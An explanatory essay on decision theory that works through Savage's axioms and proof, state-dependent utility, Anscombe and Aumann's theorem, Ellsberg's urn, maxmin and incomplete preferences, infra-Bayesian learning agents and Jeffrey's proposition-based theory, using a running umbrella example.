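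Savage argued for P2 with the story of a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys it without waiting. Savage knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance". But the businessman compares only two acts, and P2 relates four. Pawitan and Lee say the story better illustrates dominance, the principle that one act is at least as good as another if it is at least as good in every state. People with Allais's preferences can accept dominance and still violate P2, so the story gives them little reason to change their minds.

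Savage at first made the popular choices in Allais's problem. When he saw that they broke P2, he reversed his preference in the second pair and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Pawitan and Lee ask why he didn't reverse his preference in the first pair instead, since P2 requires only that the two choices match.

The case for P2 also depends on how Savage defines an act. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, points out that two acts could have the same possible outcomes while one made the better outcome more probable, and that comparing outcomes state by state would miss this difference. Savage's framework rules out such cases because the agent's choice has no influence on the state, and acts that agree in every state are the same act.

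P2 lets Savage define preference *given* an event. To find out what the walker prefers given rain, we change the two acts so that they have the same outcome in dry weather and see which one the walker prefers. By P2, the answer is the same whatever that outcome is. Given rain, the walker prefers to have the umbrella.

An event is *null* if, given that event, the agent is indifferent between all acts. The theorem gives null events probability 0. The natural reason for such indifference is certainty that the event won't happen, but there can be others. Pawitan and Lee mention a person who doesn't care what happens to their wealth after they die. If the outcomes are sums of money, any accident that kills them is a null event, so the theorem gives it probability 0 however likely they think it is.

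*P3* requires the ranking of outcomes to be the same given any event that isn't null. If the walker prefers the comfortable stroll to the wet one, they must also prefer it given rain and given a late train.

### Ranking events by betting on them

A *bet* on an event yields a better outcome if the event happens and a worse one if it doesn't, and these two outcomes are its stakes. *P5* requires that some outcome is better than some other, so that bets are possible. *P4* requires that the choice of which event to bet on doesn't depend on the stakes. If the walker would rather bet on rain than on a late train when the prize is $100, they would also rather bet on rain when the prize is a holiday. Savage then defines one event as *more probable than* another if the agent would rather bet on it.

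P2 makes this ranking behave like probability. Someone who would rather bet on horse A than on horse B would also rather bet on "A or C" than on "B or C", because adding C only means that both bets win, rather than lose, if C wins. This property corresponds to the additivity of numerical probabilities. (Many people violate it when they don't know the chances, as in Daniel Ellsberg's bets on an urn of coloured balls.) The ranking is also complete and transitive, with no event below the impossible one and the certain event above it.

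De Finetti had proposed these same conditions for "more probable than". They don't guarantee that any probability function fits the ranking. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, recall that Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample with only five states in 1959. Call the states a, b, c, d and e, and suppose that the agent considers

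- "a or c" less probable than d;
- "a or d" less probable than "b or c";
- "c or d" less probable than "a or e";
- "b or e" less probable than "a, c or d".

One can extend these four judgements to a ranking of all 32 events that meets all of de Finetti's conditions, but no probabilities fit the four judgements. If we add up the four inequalities, a, c and d appear twice on each side, and b and e appear once, so a sum would have to be smaller than itself.

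### From a ranking to numbers

To get numerical probabilities, the agent needs something to measure events against. Suppose the walker will toss a coin four times and is indifferent between bets on any two of the 16 possible results. The walker would rather bet on rain than on any 6 of these results, but would rather bet on any 7 than on rain. In a probability function that fits these preferences, each result has probability 1/16, so the probability of rain lies between 6/16 and 7/16, or 0.375 and 0.4375. With the utilities in the opening table, the umbrella is worth taking when the probability of rain is above 0.3, so the walker takes it.

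More tosses give a finer measurement. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible results. A walker whose probability of rain is 0.4 would rather bet on rain than on any 409 of these results, but would rather bet on any 410 of them than on rain, which puts the probability between 0.3994 and 0.4004.

Savage assumed *P6* instead of a coin that the agent considers fair. P6 says that if the agent prefers f to g, then for any outcome, the states can be divided into a finite number of events so improbable that changing f or g to that outcome on any one of them leaves the preference intact. For example, a walker who prefers to carry the umbrella must still prefer it if carrying it would lead to disaster only when a long enough series of coin tosses came out one particular way. P6 is therefore a continuity axiom, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Applied to bets, it implies that if rain is more probable than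 some other event, the states can be divided finely enough that rain is still more probable after any one piece is added to that event.

Savage's proof uses this to construct the equal parts that the coin would have provided:

1. It splits an event into two pieces and a remainder, so that neither piece is more probable than the other piece and the remainder together.
2. It divides the remainder in the same way, adding something to each piece and leaving a new remainder that is at most half as probable as the old one.
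3. After infinitely many such steps, what is left of the remainder is null, and the two pieces are equally probable.
4. Halving the halves gives 4 equal parts, then 8, then 16. The probability of rain is the limit, as the parts become finer, of the largest fraction of them that is no more probable than rain.

The third step relies on the remainders eventually becoming less probable than any given event that isn't null. Suppose they all stayed at least as probable as some such event. By P6, the states divide into a finite number of pieces, each less probable than this event, so every remainder is more probable than any one piece. Each remainder is at least twice as probable as the next, so the one before any given remainder is more probable than two pieces together, the one before that is more probable than four, and so on. Going back far enough from a late remainder, we would find one at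 least as probable as all the states together, which is impossible.

### From probability to utility

Once events have probabilities, every act with a finite number of outcomes corresponds to a lottery. If rain has probability 0.4, leaving the umbrella at home gives a 0.6 chance of the very comfortable stroll and a 0.4 chance of the wet one. Savage proves that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that correspond to the same lottery. Every lottery also corresponds to some act, because any event can be divided in any proportion. P2 then implies the independence axiom, and P6 implies von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, so their theorem provides the utilities.

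The four coin tosses can also measure utility. Suppose the walker prefers the comfortable stroll to a bet that yields the best stroll on 11 of the 16 results and the worst on the rest, but prefers the bet if it yields the best stroll on 12. The utility of the comfortable stroll then lies between 0.6875 and 0.75. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of at most 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and carrying it has at least 0.6875, so the walker should carry it. We can reach this conclusion from a few choices between bets, without any number from the opening table.

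*P7* deals with acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. If f is at least as good as every outcome g could yield within some event, then f must be at least as good as g given that event, and the same holds with "at most as good". Lorenz Hartmann showed in 2020 that P7 makes P3 redundant, though only if the agent ranks such acts.

### What the axioms cost

Constant acts have attracted the most criticism. In one of Savage's examples, a man finishing an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to break in a sixth, which may be rotten. One possible outcome is a good six-egg omelette. The constant act for this outcome produces it even if the sixth egg is rotten, and the man must rank this act among the others. Gaifman and Liu accept that he could imagine such a miracle, but object that he would have to weigh it on a par with real possibilities.

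Describing the outcomes differently doesn't help much. Bradley prefers £100 to a case of wine, but not if inflation is high, which violates P3. We could satisfy P3 by making the outcome more specific, as in "£100 when inflation is low". But the constant act for this outcome would have to yield it even when inflation is high. Adding detail to an outcome's description therefore makes P3 easier to satisfy, but its constant act makes less sense.

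The game theorist Robert Aumann raised an objection of this kind in a 1971 letter to Savage. Savage replied that impossible acts "serve something like construction lines in geometry", and that one can judge how attractive they are without being able to perform them. He also suggested that outcomes are ultimately experiences, whose value doesn't depend on the state of the world. Bradley rejects both replies. He would rather be amused than sad, but not if a close friend has died. With life insurance, one outcome is "paid out and dead", which can't occur in any state where he is alive. Even if he could prefer "paid out and alive" to this outcome supposing that he is alive, Bradley sees no reason why rationality should require the same preference supposing that he is dead, when he might be indifferent. Construction lines are harmless in geometry because one can draw them, but it is less clear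 that the cook has any attitude to the miraculous omelette for the theorem to measure.

Utility must also be bounded, as Peter Fishburn showed in 1970. If it had no upper limit, there could be a gamble on repeated coin tosses that yields a utility of 2 if the first head comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds 1 to the expected utility, so the gamble is better than any single prize. If the first prize is improved and the rest stay the same, the new gamble is better than the original, because it is better if the first toss lands heads and the same otherwise. But the original is better than every prize the new gamble could yield, so by P7 it is at least as good as the new gamble, which is a contradiction.

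Savage's probabilities are only finitely additive, which Pawitan and Lee consider a serious loss. Suppose someone picks two positive integers separately, with no number favoured. Whatever the first number is, only finitely many integers are less than or equal to it, so the second number is larger with probability 1. By the same reasoning, whatever the second number is, the first is larger with probability 1. The probability that the second number is larger is therefore 1 if we average over the possible values of the first, but 0 if we average over the values of the second.

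Savage's theory also requires states to be independent of what the agent does, so, as Bradley notes, preferences among acts reveal no degree of belief about anything the agent can influence, including which act it will choose. The theory further requires the agent to be a perfect logician, who, Savage remarked, would know the answer to every decidable question in mathematics.

### Does P6 bind anyone?

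P6 can hold only if there are infinitely many states, so it is a structural axiom, meaning that it describes the world and places no rational requirement on anyone's preferences. Writers disagree about how many of the other axioms are structural. Bradley reports that the philosopher Patrick Suppes counted only P5 and P6 as structural, while Joyce added completeness and the requirement that every function from states to outcomes is an act. Bradley sees only transitivity and the sure-thing principle as clear principles of rational preference. He reads P3 as a rule for describing outcomes, and P4 as a condition on how beliefs and preferences fit together.

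The usual defence of P6 is to add imaginary coin tosses, and Gaifman and Liu prove that a version of this works. If some probability function fits an agent's ranking of finitely many events, we can split the states repeatedly until the enlarged ranking satisfies P6, while keeping the original events in the same order.

But this doesn't work for the agent with the five states. If its enlarged ranking met all the conditions, then by the theorem some probability function would fit that ranking, and would therefore fit the original five states too. No function does, so P6 excludes some beliefs that P1 to P5 allow. A defender could reply that such beliefs were already faulty, since the agent would have to revise them as soon as it thought about a coin. That may be right, but it treats P6 as a requirement of rationality after all.

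### Proofs that assume less

Savage's halving procedure joins infinitely many events into one, so he had to assume that any such union is itself an event. He thought this a peculiar assumption for a theory of finite additivity but saw no way to avoid it; Gaifman and Liu later found one. Their proof splits every piece repeatedly without completing the halving, and keeps a remainder from each split. It shrinks the remainders until together they are far less probable than any single piece, then adds them all to one of the pieces. In the resulting partition, any *r* + 1 pieces are at least as probable as any other *r*, which is enough to determine the probabilities as the number of pieces grows.

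The new proof then works with only as many states as there are whole numbers, while Savage needed at least as many as there are real numbers. De Finetti and the mathematician Bernard Koopman had assumed that the states divide into arbitrarily many equally probable parts. Savage found P6 more intuitive, but was surprised that it implied their axiom. Gaifman and Liu show that the implication depends on the infinite unions. Without them, an agent can satisfy P6 even if no event has a probability of exactly ½.

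Their second result reduces the number of constant acts to two, provided that every act has only finitely many outcomes. Suppose the cook can get either of two prizes whether or not the egg is rotten, and assign utility 0 to the worse prize and 1 to the better. To measure the utility of the six-egg omelette, we use an act that yields the omelette if the egg is good and the worse prize if it is rotten. Say the egg is good with probability 0.8. The cook is indifferent between this act and a bet that yields the better prize on part of the good-egg event, with a total probability of 0.6, and the worse prize otherwise. The omelette's utility is then 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the cook never has to consider a good omelette made with a rotten egg.

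Restriction to finitely many outcomes makes P7 unnecessary and so removes the argument that utility is bounded. Savage had considered this restriction and objected that the same reasoning would make infinite sets irrelevant to all of applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu answer that Savage wanted a philosophical foundation for personal probability, which only has to cover choices among finitely many options.

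Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, replace P6 with two weaker conditions. The first rules out an infinite sequence of disjoint, non-null events that are equally probable. No probability function allows such a sequence, because enough of these events would have a total probability above 1. The second, *solvability*, applies when an act f is worse than g but would become better than g if we improved its outcome throughout some event. It requires that making the same improvement on only some part of that event would make f exactly as good as g.

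Their proof measures probability much as the walker did with the coin. It divides the states into equally probable small events, with a leftover less probable than any one of them. If rain is more probable than *k* of these events together but not more probable than *k* + 1, its probability has a lower and an upper bound, and the bounds converge as the events become less probable. The proof then finds utilities without turning acts into lotteries. It replaces each outcome of an act with an equally good bet between the best and worst outcomes, one event at a time, which P2 allows. The whole act becomes a single bet on the best outcome, and the probability of winning it is the act's expected utility.

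Countable additivity is optional in this version. It holds if and only if the agent satisfies one further condition, which applies to any sequence of events where each is contained in the one before and no state is common to them all. If an act is better than some outcome, it must also be better than a bet that improves on that outcome only if a late enough event in the sequence happens. The theorem also covers some finite sets of states, but only if the states that aren't null are equally probable and the outcomes come in two grades. The walker has two unequally probable states and three grades of stroll, so he still needs the coin. Abdellaoui and Wakker also keep the constant acts.

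### State-dependent utility

The theorem reveals the agent's beliefs, as is often claimed, only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, more than one probability function can fit the same preferences. For example, a patient about to have an operation may be indifferent between winning $100 if it fails and winning $100 if it succeeds. This could be because the patient thinks the two results are equally likely and values the money equally in both cases, or because the patient is fairly confident of success but expects to need money much more after a failure.

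| Description | Operation fails: probability × utility of $100 | Operation succeeds: probability × utility of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same utility in both states | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Utility depends on the state | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 0.75 × ⅔ = 0.5 |

If the second description multiplies the utility of every outcome by 2 in the first state and by ⅔ in the second, every act has the same expected utility under both descriptions. We therefore can't tell from the patient's choices which description is correct. Both sets of beliefs obey the laws of probability, and the patient maximises expected utility under both, whereas the alternative beliefs in Zynda's example broke those laws and needed a different decision rule.

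Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general formula. We can replace the probabilities with any others that are positive in the same states, provided we multiply the utilities in each state by the old probability divided by the new one. For the walker, we could change the probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.5 by multiplying utilities by 0.8 in rain and by 1.2 in dry weather. P3 doesn't prevent this, because it concerns only the order of the outcomes in each state, and multiplying by a positive number preserves that order. P4 doesn't prevent it either, because the patient would still bet on the same events whatever the prize.

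The difference doesn't affect what the patient should choose, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how likely the patient thinks the operation is to fail, and to statisticians who want to use Savage's theorem to show that a prior expresses someone's beliefs.

Ramsey's method of deriving both quantities has the same problem. He starts with an "ethically neutral" proposition, whose truth doesn't matter to the agent apart from any prize that depends on it. If the agent is indifferent between getting the better of two prizes when the proposition is true and getting it when the proposition is false, Ramsey takes its degree of belief to be ½. He then uses bets on this proposition to compare differences in value between outcomes, which gives a scale of utility for measuring other beliefs. For example, a walker who is indifferent between the comfortable stroll for certain and a gamble that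 yields the best stroll if the train is late and the worst if it isn't must believe to degree 0.7 that the train will be late. Baccelli objects that the patient's indifference looks just like a belief of ½ in a neutral proposition, so assuming that the proposition is neutral amounts to assuming that the problem is already solved.

One reply is to consider agents whose choices contain more information. The economist Jacques Drèze studied people who can influence which state occurs, such as a patient who can improve the chance of success by preparing well. The patient's probabilities then vary with the bet they hold. To get the same choices from different probabilities, we would also have to multiply the utilities by different numbers for different bets. If we assume that utilities don't vary with the bet, the choices rule out some alternative beliefs, and in favourable cases all of them.

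Baccelli shows that this reasoning doesn't require the agent to have any influence over the state. It also applies to a cautious agent who considers several probability functions and judges each act by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility, since the probabilities again vary with the act. But it doesn't work for the agent Savage describes, who maximises expected utility and has no influence over the states, because that agent uses the same probabilities for every act. Choices therefore reveal least about the beliefs of this kind of agent.

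Another approach gives the agent more to choose between. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, agents choose strategies, which specify an action and a bet for each observation they might make. Under its axioms, a pattern in these choices identifies the bets that have the same utility in every state, which makes it possible to derive unique probabilities.

We could also ask the patient how likely the operation is to fail. Robert Nau, a decision theorist, thinks that belief has to be a basic notion and that we learn about it from what people say. In an earlier paper, *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. Both proposals give up on deriving beliefs from choices alone, though Baccelli's still derives them from preferences. They fit well with the view in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* that descriptions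 which fit the same preferences can still differ psychologically. On that view, the patient may really be confident of success even if no choice between bets could show it.

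## Anscombe and Aumann: known chances used to measure unknown ones

Much of Savage's proof constructs equally probable events from the agent's preferences. In 1963, the statistician Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann started instead with a roulette wheel whose chances everyone knows. *About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023) describes their wheel as a yardstick for events whose chances nobody knows.

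In this theory an act yields a lottery in each state. Anscombe and Aumann called such acts "horse lotteries", because a horse race settles the state before the wheel settles the prize. For the walker, the weather takes the place of the race. We offer the walker a choice between an act that yields the best stroll if it rains and the worst if it doesn't, and a spin of the wheel that yields the best stroll with a known chance and the worst otherwise. If the walker is indifferent when that chance is 0.4, then 0.4 is their probability of rain. The theorem has to show that numbers found this way obey the laws of probability and are the right weights for every other decision.

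### From a sum over states to a probability

Anscombe and Aumann assumed expected utility both for lotteries over prizes and for lotteries over acts, and added two axioms to connect them. Most economists now use a version that Peter Fishburn published in 1970. It applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms directly to acts, where mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries state by state. It also requires that the agent prefer some act to another and that the ranking satisfy *monotonicity*, meaning that if one act's lottery is at least as good as another's in every state, the first act is at least as good as the second.

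Since acts mix just as lotteries do, von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument gives each act a value *U*, and the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts. To see that *U* adds across states, write (P, Q) for the act that yields lottery P in rain and Q in dry weather, and let W be the wet stroll. An even mixture of (P, Q) and (W, W) is the same act as an even mixture of (P, W) and (W, Q), because both yield half P and half W in rain, and half Q and half W in dry weather. Therefore

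*U*(P, Q) + *U*(W, W) = *U*(P, W) + *U*(W, Q).

If we set *U*(W, W) to 0, the value of any act is a value for what it yields in rain plus a value for what it yields in dry weather. The walker's values might be these:

| | Wet stroll | Comfortable stroll | Very comfortable stroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| Dry | 0 | 0.42 | 0.6 |

Carrying the umbrella is worth 0.28 + 0.42 = 0.7, and leaving it is worth 0 + 0.6 = 0.6, as before. But nothing so far requires the two rows to be proportional. For example, the comfortable stroll could be worth 0.1 in rain and 0.42 in dry weather. The University of Pittsburgh economics lecture *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025) calls this a state-dependent representation and points out that it doesn't determine unique probabilities.

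Monotonicity makes the rows proportional. The walker is indifferent between the comfortable stroll and a 0.7 chance of the best one. By monotonicity, the walker must also be indifferent to swapping one for the other in rain alone, so in rain the comfortable stroll is worth 0.7 times as much as the best. The same holds in dry weather. Each row is therefore a single utility scale (0, 0.7, 1) multiplied by a weight, here 0.4 or 0.6. The weights can't be negative, because monotonicity also prevents the best stroll from being worth less than the worst in any state. If we set the value of getting the best stroll in both states to 1, the weights add up to 1 and are the walker's probabilities.

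### What the wheel saves and what it costs

This proof needs only two states and no axiom like P6 about ever less probable events. Duarte (2026) suggests in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* that this simplicity has made the proof the most popular alternative to Savage's derivation.

In exchange, a sceptic must grant that some probabilities exist and that the agent already maximises expected utility with them. Savage's theorem assumes neither. Anscombe and Aumann's theorem then extends the laws of probability from these known chances to events such as rain. The agent must also take the stated chances at face value. *A subjective spin on roulette wheels* warns that people may distort them. If the walker treats a stated chance of 0.4 as though it were 0.5, the wheel gives the wrong probability for rain. The paper also shows how to define mixtures of acts without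 any randomising device.

Like Savage's theorem, this one uses constant acts and leaves the problem of state-dependent utility unsolved, because the patient's choices would still fit more than one set of beliefs.

Mixing acts state by state also treats two procedures as equivalent. The walker could spin the wheel to pick an act and then see the weather, or see the weather and then spin the wheel for the prize. Anscombe and Aumann stated indifference to this order as an axiom. Fishburn made it part of the definition of an act.

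Someone who wants only the probabilities can assume less. Bastianello and Vergopoulos consider bets that win on certain combinations of weather and wheel. Under one of their axioms, two bets that are equally good in each kind of weather are equally good overall. Under the other, if a bet on rain is as good as a bet on some result of the wheel, the two bets remain equally good if both must also win on an independent spin, and if both gain the same extra ways to win when that spin fails. These axioms determine a probability for rain without any utility scale beyond a good prize and a bad one.

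### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 if a ball drawn at random has a colour they bet on. Daniel Ellsberg described choices of this kind in 1961. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, but would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue".

No probability function fits both preferences. The first requires green to be less probable than red. Both bets in the second pair win on blue, so the second preference requires green to be more probable than red.

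In Anscombe and Aumann's framework, these people violate independence. They have no reason to favour green over blue, so they are indifferent between those two bets. Independence then requires an even mixture of the two bets to be exactly as good as the bet on green. But the mixture gives a half chance of the prize if the ball is green or blue, so the overall chance of winning is ½ × 200/300 = ⅓ whatever the proportions of green and blue. Mixing therefore removes the uncertainty that bothered them and gives the same known chance as the bet on red, which they prefer to the bet on green.

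This reasoning assumes that the coin toss behind the mixture can come after the draw. A person who tosses first ends up with a bet on green or a bet on blue, and may not see that as an improvement.

### A set of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, keep the other axioms and weaken independence. Their *certainty-independence* requires only that two acts keep their order when each is mixed in the same way with the same constant act. A constant act yields the same lottery in every state, so it can't offset the risks of another act. They add *uncertainty aversion*, which requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be at least as good as either.

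Under these axioms, the agent has a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The agent calculates each act's expected utility under every function in the set and ranks acts by the lowest result, a rule called *maxmin*. The set is closed and convex, so it includes every weighted average of its members, and the agent's preferences determine it uniquely.

For the urn, suppose the set contains every probability function that gives red ⅓ and corresponds to between 50 and 150 green balls. With a utility of 1 for the prize and 0 for nothing, the bets have these values:

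| Bet | Lowest expected utility | Where the minimum occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | everywhere |
| Green | 1/6 | 50 green balls |
| Blue | 1/6 | 150 green balls |
| Red or blue | 1/2 | 150 green balls |
| Green or blue | 2/3 | everywhere |
| Even mixture of green and blue | 1/3 | everywhere |

The person prefers a bet on red to a bet on green, and a bet on "green or blue" to a bet on "red or blue", as in Ellsberg's choices. The set describes the person's preferences and need not include every proportion the evidence allows. If it ran from 0 to 200 green balls, the bet on green would be worth nothing to the person.

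The proof resembles the half-space theorem for contracts. Preferences among constant acts still satisfy full independence, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides the utilities. Every act is as good as some constant act, and its value is that constant act's utility. Certainty-independence implies that adding the same amount of utility in every state raises an act's value by that amount, and that multiplying all the utilities by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number. Uncertainty aversion implies that the acts above any given value form a convex set.

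For each act, a hyperplane therefore separates the better acts from the act itself, and the direction perpendicular to it gives a probability function. Under this function, the act's expected utility equals its value, and every other act's expected utility is at least that other act's value. The set consists of one such function for each act, together with their averages and limits. With full independence, the same hyperplane would work for every act, and the set would have one member.

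Schmeidler had earlier weakened independence differently, by requiring it only for acts whose outcomes rise and fall together across the states. The result is a single measure of belief that need not be additive. To value an act, the agent starts with its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the degree of belief in getting at least that much. For the walker who believed in rain to degree 0.4 and in dry weather to degree 0.8, carrying the umbrella is worth 0.7 however we draw the table, and leaving it is worth 0.8, so the inconsistency from the opening section disappears. For an agent averse to uncertainty, Schmeidler's rule gives the same ranking as maxmin over a suitable set. Maxmin doesn't depend on the roulette wheel either, since Ozdenoren and colleagues derived it for acts of Savage's kind.

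### Dropping completeness

Aumann, as Duarte recalls, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, require completeness only for constant acts and keep full independence. They again obtain a set of probabilities, but now one act is at least as good as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high under *every* member of the set, a rule that goes back to Truman Bewley.

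With the same set for the urn, red and green are now incomparable, because green is less probable than red if there are 50 green balls and more probable if there are 150. The even mixture of green and blue is exactly as good as red, because both have a ⅓ chance of winning under every member of the set.

A person who can't compare two bets may still have to choose one. Gilboa and colleagues therefore give the person two rankings, one incomplete and one complete. The incomplete ranking contains the choices that the person can convince others are right, and the complete one contains the choices that others can't convince the person are wrong. The complete ranking must agree with the incomplete one on every pair of acts that the incomplete one ranks. A further condition, *caution*, requires the complete ranking to put a constant act at least as high as an uncertain one unless the incomplete ranking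 puts the uncertain act at least as high as the constant one. If the complete ranking also satisfies certainty-independence and the basic axioms, it is maxmin over the same set of probabilities.

So the pessimism comes from the assumption of caution. Without that assumption, a person could complete the ranking by picking one probability function from the set and maximising expected utility. Gilboa and colleagues concede that the assumption is demanding.

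Incompleteness also complicates the step that made the walker's two rows proportional. In the quantum version of the theorem, which Duarte studies, the agent's overall ranking can be state-independent even though some of the utility functions that represent it are not, so Duarte has to impose state independence on those functions directly.

### Infra-Bayesianism

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy uses sets of probabilities for a different purpose. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as a framework for handling *non-realizability* in reinforcement learning, the situation in which none of the agent's hypotheses is true. AIXI's guarantees hold only if the prior gives the real environment positive weight. An agent in the physical world can't meet this condition with hypotheses simple enough to compute, because the world contains the agent itself and perhaps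 other agents more complex than it is.

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020) proposes hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, "every other bit is a 0" corresponds to the set of all probability functions under which every other bit is a 0, with no constraint on the remaining bits. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can use physical laws and common habits to predict how vehicles move, but can only put limits on what individual drivers will do.

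Such an agent can't expect to match the best policy for the real environment, so Appel and Kosoy compare it with a weaker standard, the best reward that its true hypothesis guarantees. Its *regret* is its total shortfall from that standard. They define a measure of how hard a class of hypotheses is to learn, based on how much an agent can lose to hypotheses it can't yet distinguish from its current beliefs. This measure determines which classes allow regret to grow no faster than a power of *T* with an exponent below 1, where *T* is the number of rounds. Their algorithm takes too much computation to be practical.

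In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* introduced a learner that runs in polynomial time. In each round the learner picks an action, and an adversary picks any distribution of outcomes whose average satisfies certain linear equations, which the learner doesn't know. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the learner keeps a set of average outcomes that it has reason to think possible. It plays the action with the best worst case in that set, and enlarges the set when results fall outside it. The full algorithm's regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so with a hundred times as many rounds, the average regret per round falls about tenfold. No learner can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, which suggests there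 is little room to extend the result.

The first working infra-Bayesian agent appeared in May 2026. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested it on a slot machine with two arms, which pay out with chances of 0.7 and 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also sometimes costs the player 1,000. The table shows median total regret, measured against the best policy for the actual world.

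| Share of risky worlds | Infra-Bayesian | Bayesian, correct prior | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 (the correct prior) |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster without needing a prior for risky worlds, but its caution makes it do worse when the world is safe. Both agents had the safe and risky worlds among their hypotheses, so the experiment tests the effect of a badly wrong prior, not of the missing hypotheses that motivate the theory.

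### Free information and broken plans

The standard objection to maxmin concerns what happens when the agent learns something. Suppose the person at the urn plans to bet on "green or blue", worth ⅔, rather than "red or blue", worth ½. Before they choose, someone offers to tell them for free whether the ball is blue.

If the ball is blue, both bets win. If it isn't, the person updates each probability function by Bayes' rule. With 50 green balls, 50 of the 150 non-blue balls are green, and with 150 green balls, 150 of the 250 are. The probability of green therefore lies between ⅓ and ⅗, and that of red between ⅖ and ⅔. Red now has the higher minimum probability, so the person abandons the plan and bets on "red or blue".

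Whichever answer they hear, they will do as well as if they had bet on "red or blue" from the start. Before hearing the answer, they value that bet at ½ and the original plan at ⅔. A person who foresees this will refuse the free information, and would even pay not to hear it. Someone who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule never has this reason to avoid free information.

Diffractor and Vanessa found the same conflict in a coin-guessing game and designed an update rule to remove it. The agent does not rescale the original probabilities, and it adds what its policy would have earned in the cases it has now ruled out. When the person at the urn hears "not blue", they add the probability of blue to the value of each bet, since both bets would have won if the ball were blue. "Green or blue" is still worth ⅔ and "red or blue" ½, so the person keeps to the plan and the information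 does no harm. When the set has only one member, the agent chooses as an ordinary Bayesian would, and in the tests by Aryal and colleagues the two agents' results were then identical.

But the person's choice now depends on what the bets would have paid on blue, even though blue has been ruled out. If neither bet had paid out on blue, the same person, on hearing "not blue", would compare ⅙ for green with ⅓ for red and choose red, although the remaining balls and prizes are the same in both cases. This violates Hammond's condition that an agent should consider only what is still possible, so anyone who thinks resolute choice is irrational will also object to the new rule.

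The rule also does not remove the pessimism. Aryal and colleagues describe a machine whose first arm pays out with a chance between 0.3 and 0.7 and whose second pays out with a chance between 0.4 and 0.8. The chances may change at every step. Their agent always plays the second arm, even if the first keeps paying more. They argue in its defense that an adversary might be making the first arm look attractive, but on an ordinary machine the agent would lose money.

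Appel and Kosoy have a partial answer. The agent can also consider narrower hypotheses, such as one on which the first arm always pays at least 0.6. If one of these is true, an agent with low regret will come to earn at least about as much as that hypothesis guarantees. The agent therefore needs hypotheses narrow enough to guarantee a good reward but simple enough to compute. If useful hypotheses about the real world turn out to be almost as detailed as complete descriptions of it, an infra-Bayesian agent will have the same difficulty as a Bayesian one.

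## Jeffrey and Bolker: preference among propositions instead of acts

Savage, Anscombe and Aumann separate an agent's acts from the things it has beliefs about, so the agent assigns no probability to its own acts. This is awkward for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. A walker who knows their own habits may think they will probably take the umbrella and so leave the raincoat at home.

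*Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, a LessWrong post, proposes that a theory of such an agent should cover every proposition the agent can consider, including those about itself (*richness*), and leave out whatever the agent thinks impossible (*austerity*). Savage's theory violates austerity too, because the agent must rank acts such as one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, connects this problem to causation. To rank an act that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, the agent has to imagine a coin that controls the weather, which contradicts what it believes about coins.

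### One set of propositions

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that the agent rank propositions instead. A proposition is a set of possible worlds, namely those in which it is true, and every proposition has both a probability *P* and a utility *U*. If A and B exclude each other, then

*U*(A or B) = [*P*(A)*U*(A) + *P*(B)*U*(B)] / [*P*(A) + *P*(B)].

The utility of "A or B" is therefore an average of the utilities of A and B, weighted by how probable each is if one of them is true. Suppose the walker thinks there is a 0.6 chance that they will take the umbrella, whatever the weather.

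| Proposition | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take it, rain | 0.24 | 0.7 |
| Take it, dry | 0.36 | 0.7 |
| Leave it, rain | 0.16 | 0 |
| Leave it, dry | 0.24 | 1 |

The utility of a proposition measures how welcome it would be as news. "I take the umbrella" has utility 0.7 and "I leave it" has utility 0.24/0.4 = 0.6, as before. But rain now has a utility too, 0.24 × 0.7/0.4 = 0.42, which would be higher if the walker were more confident of having the umbrella.

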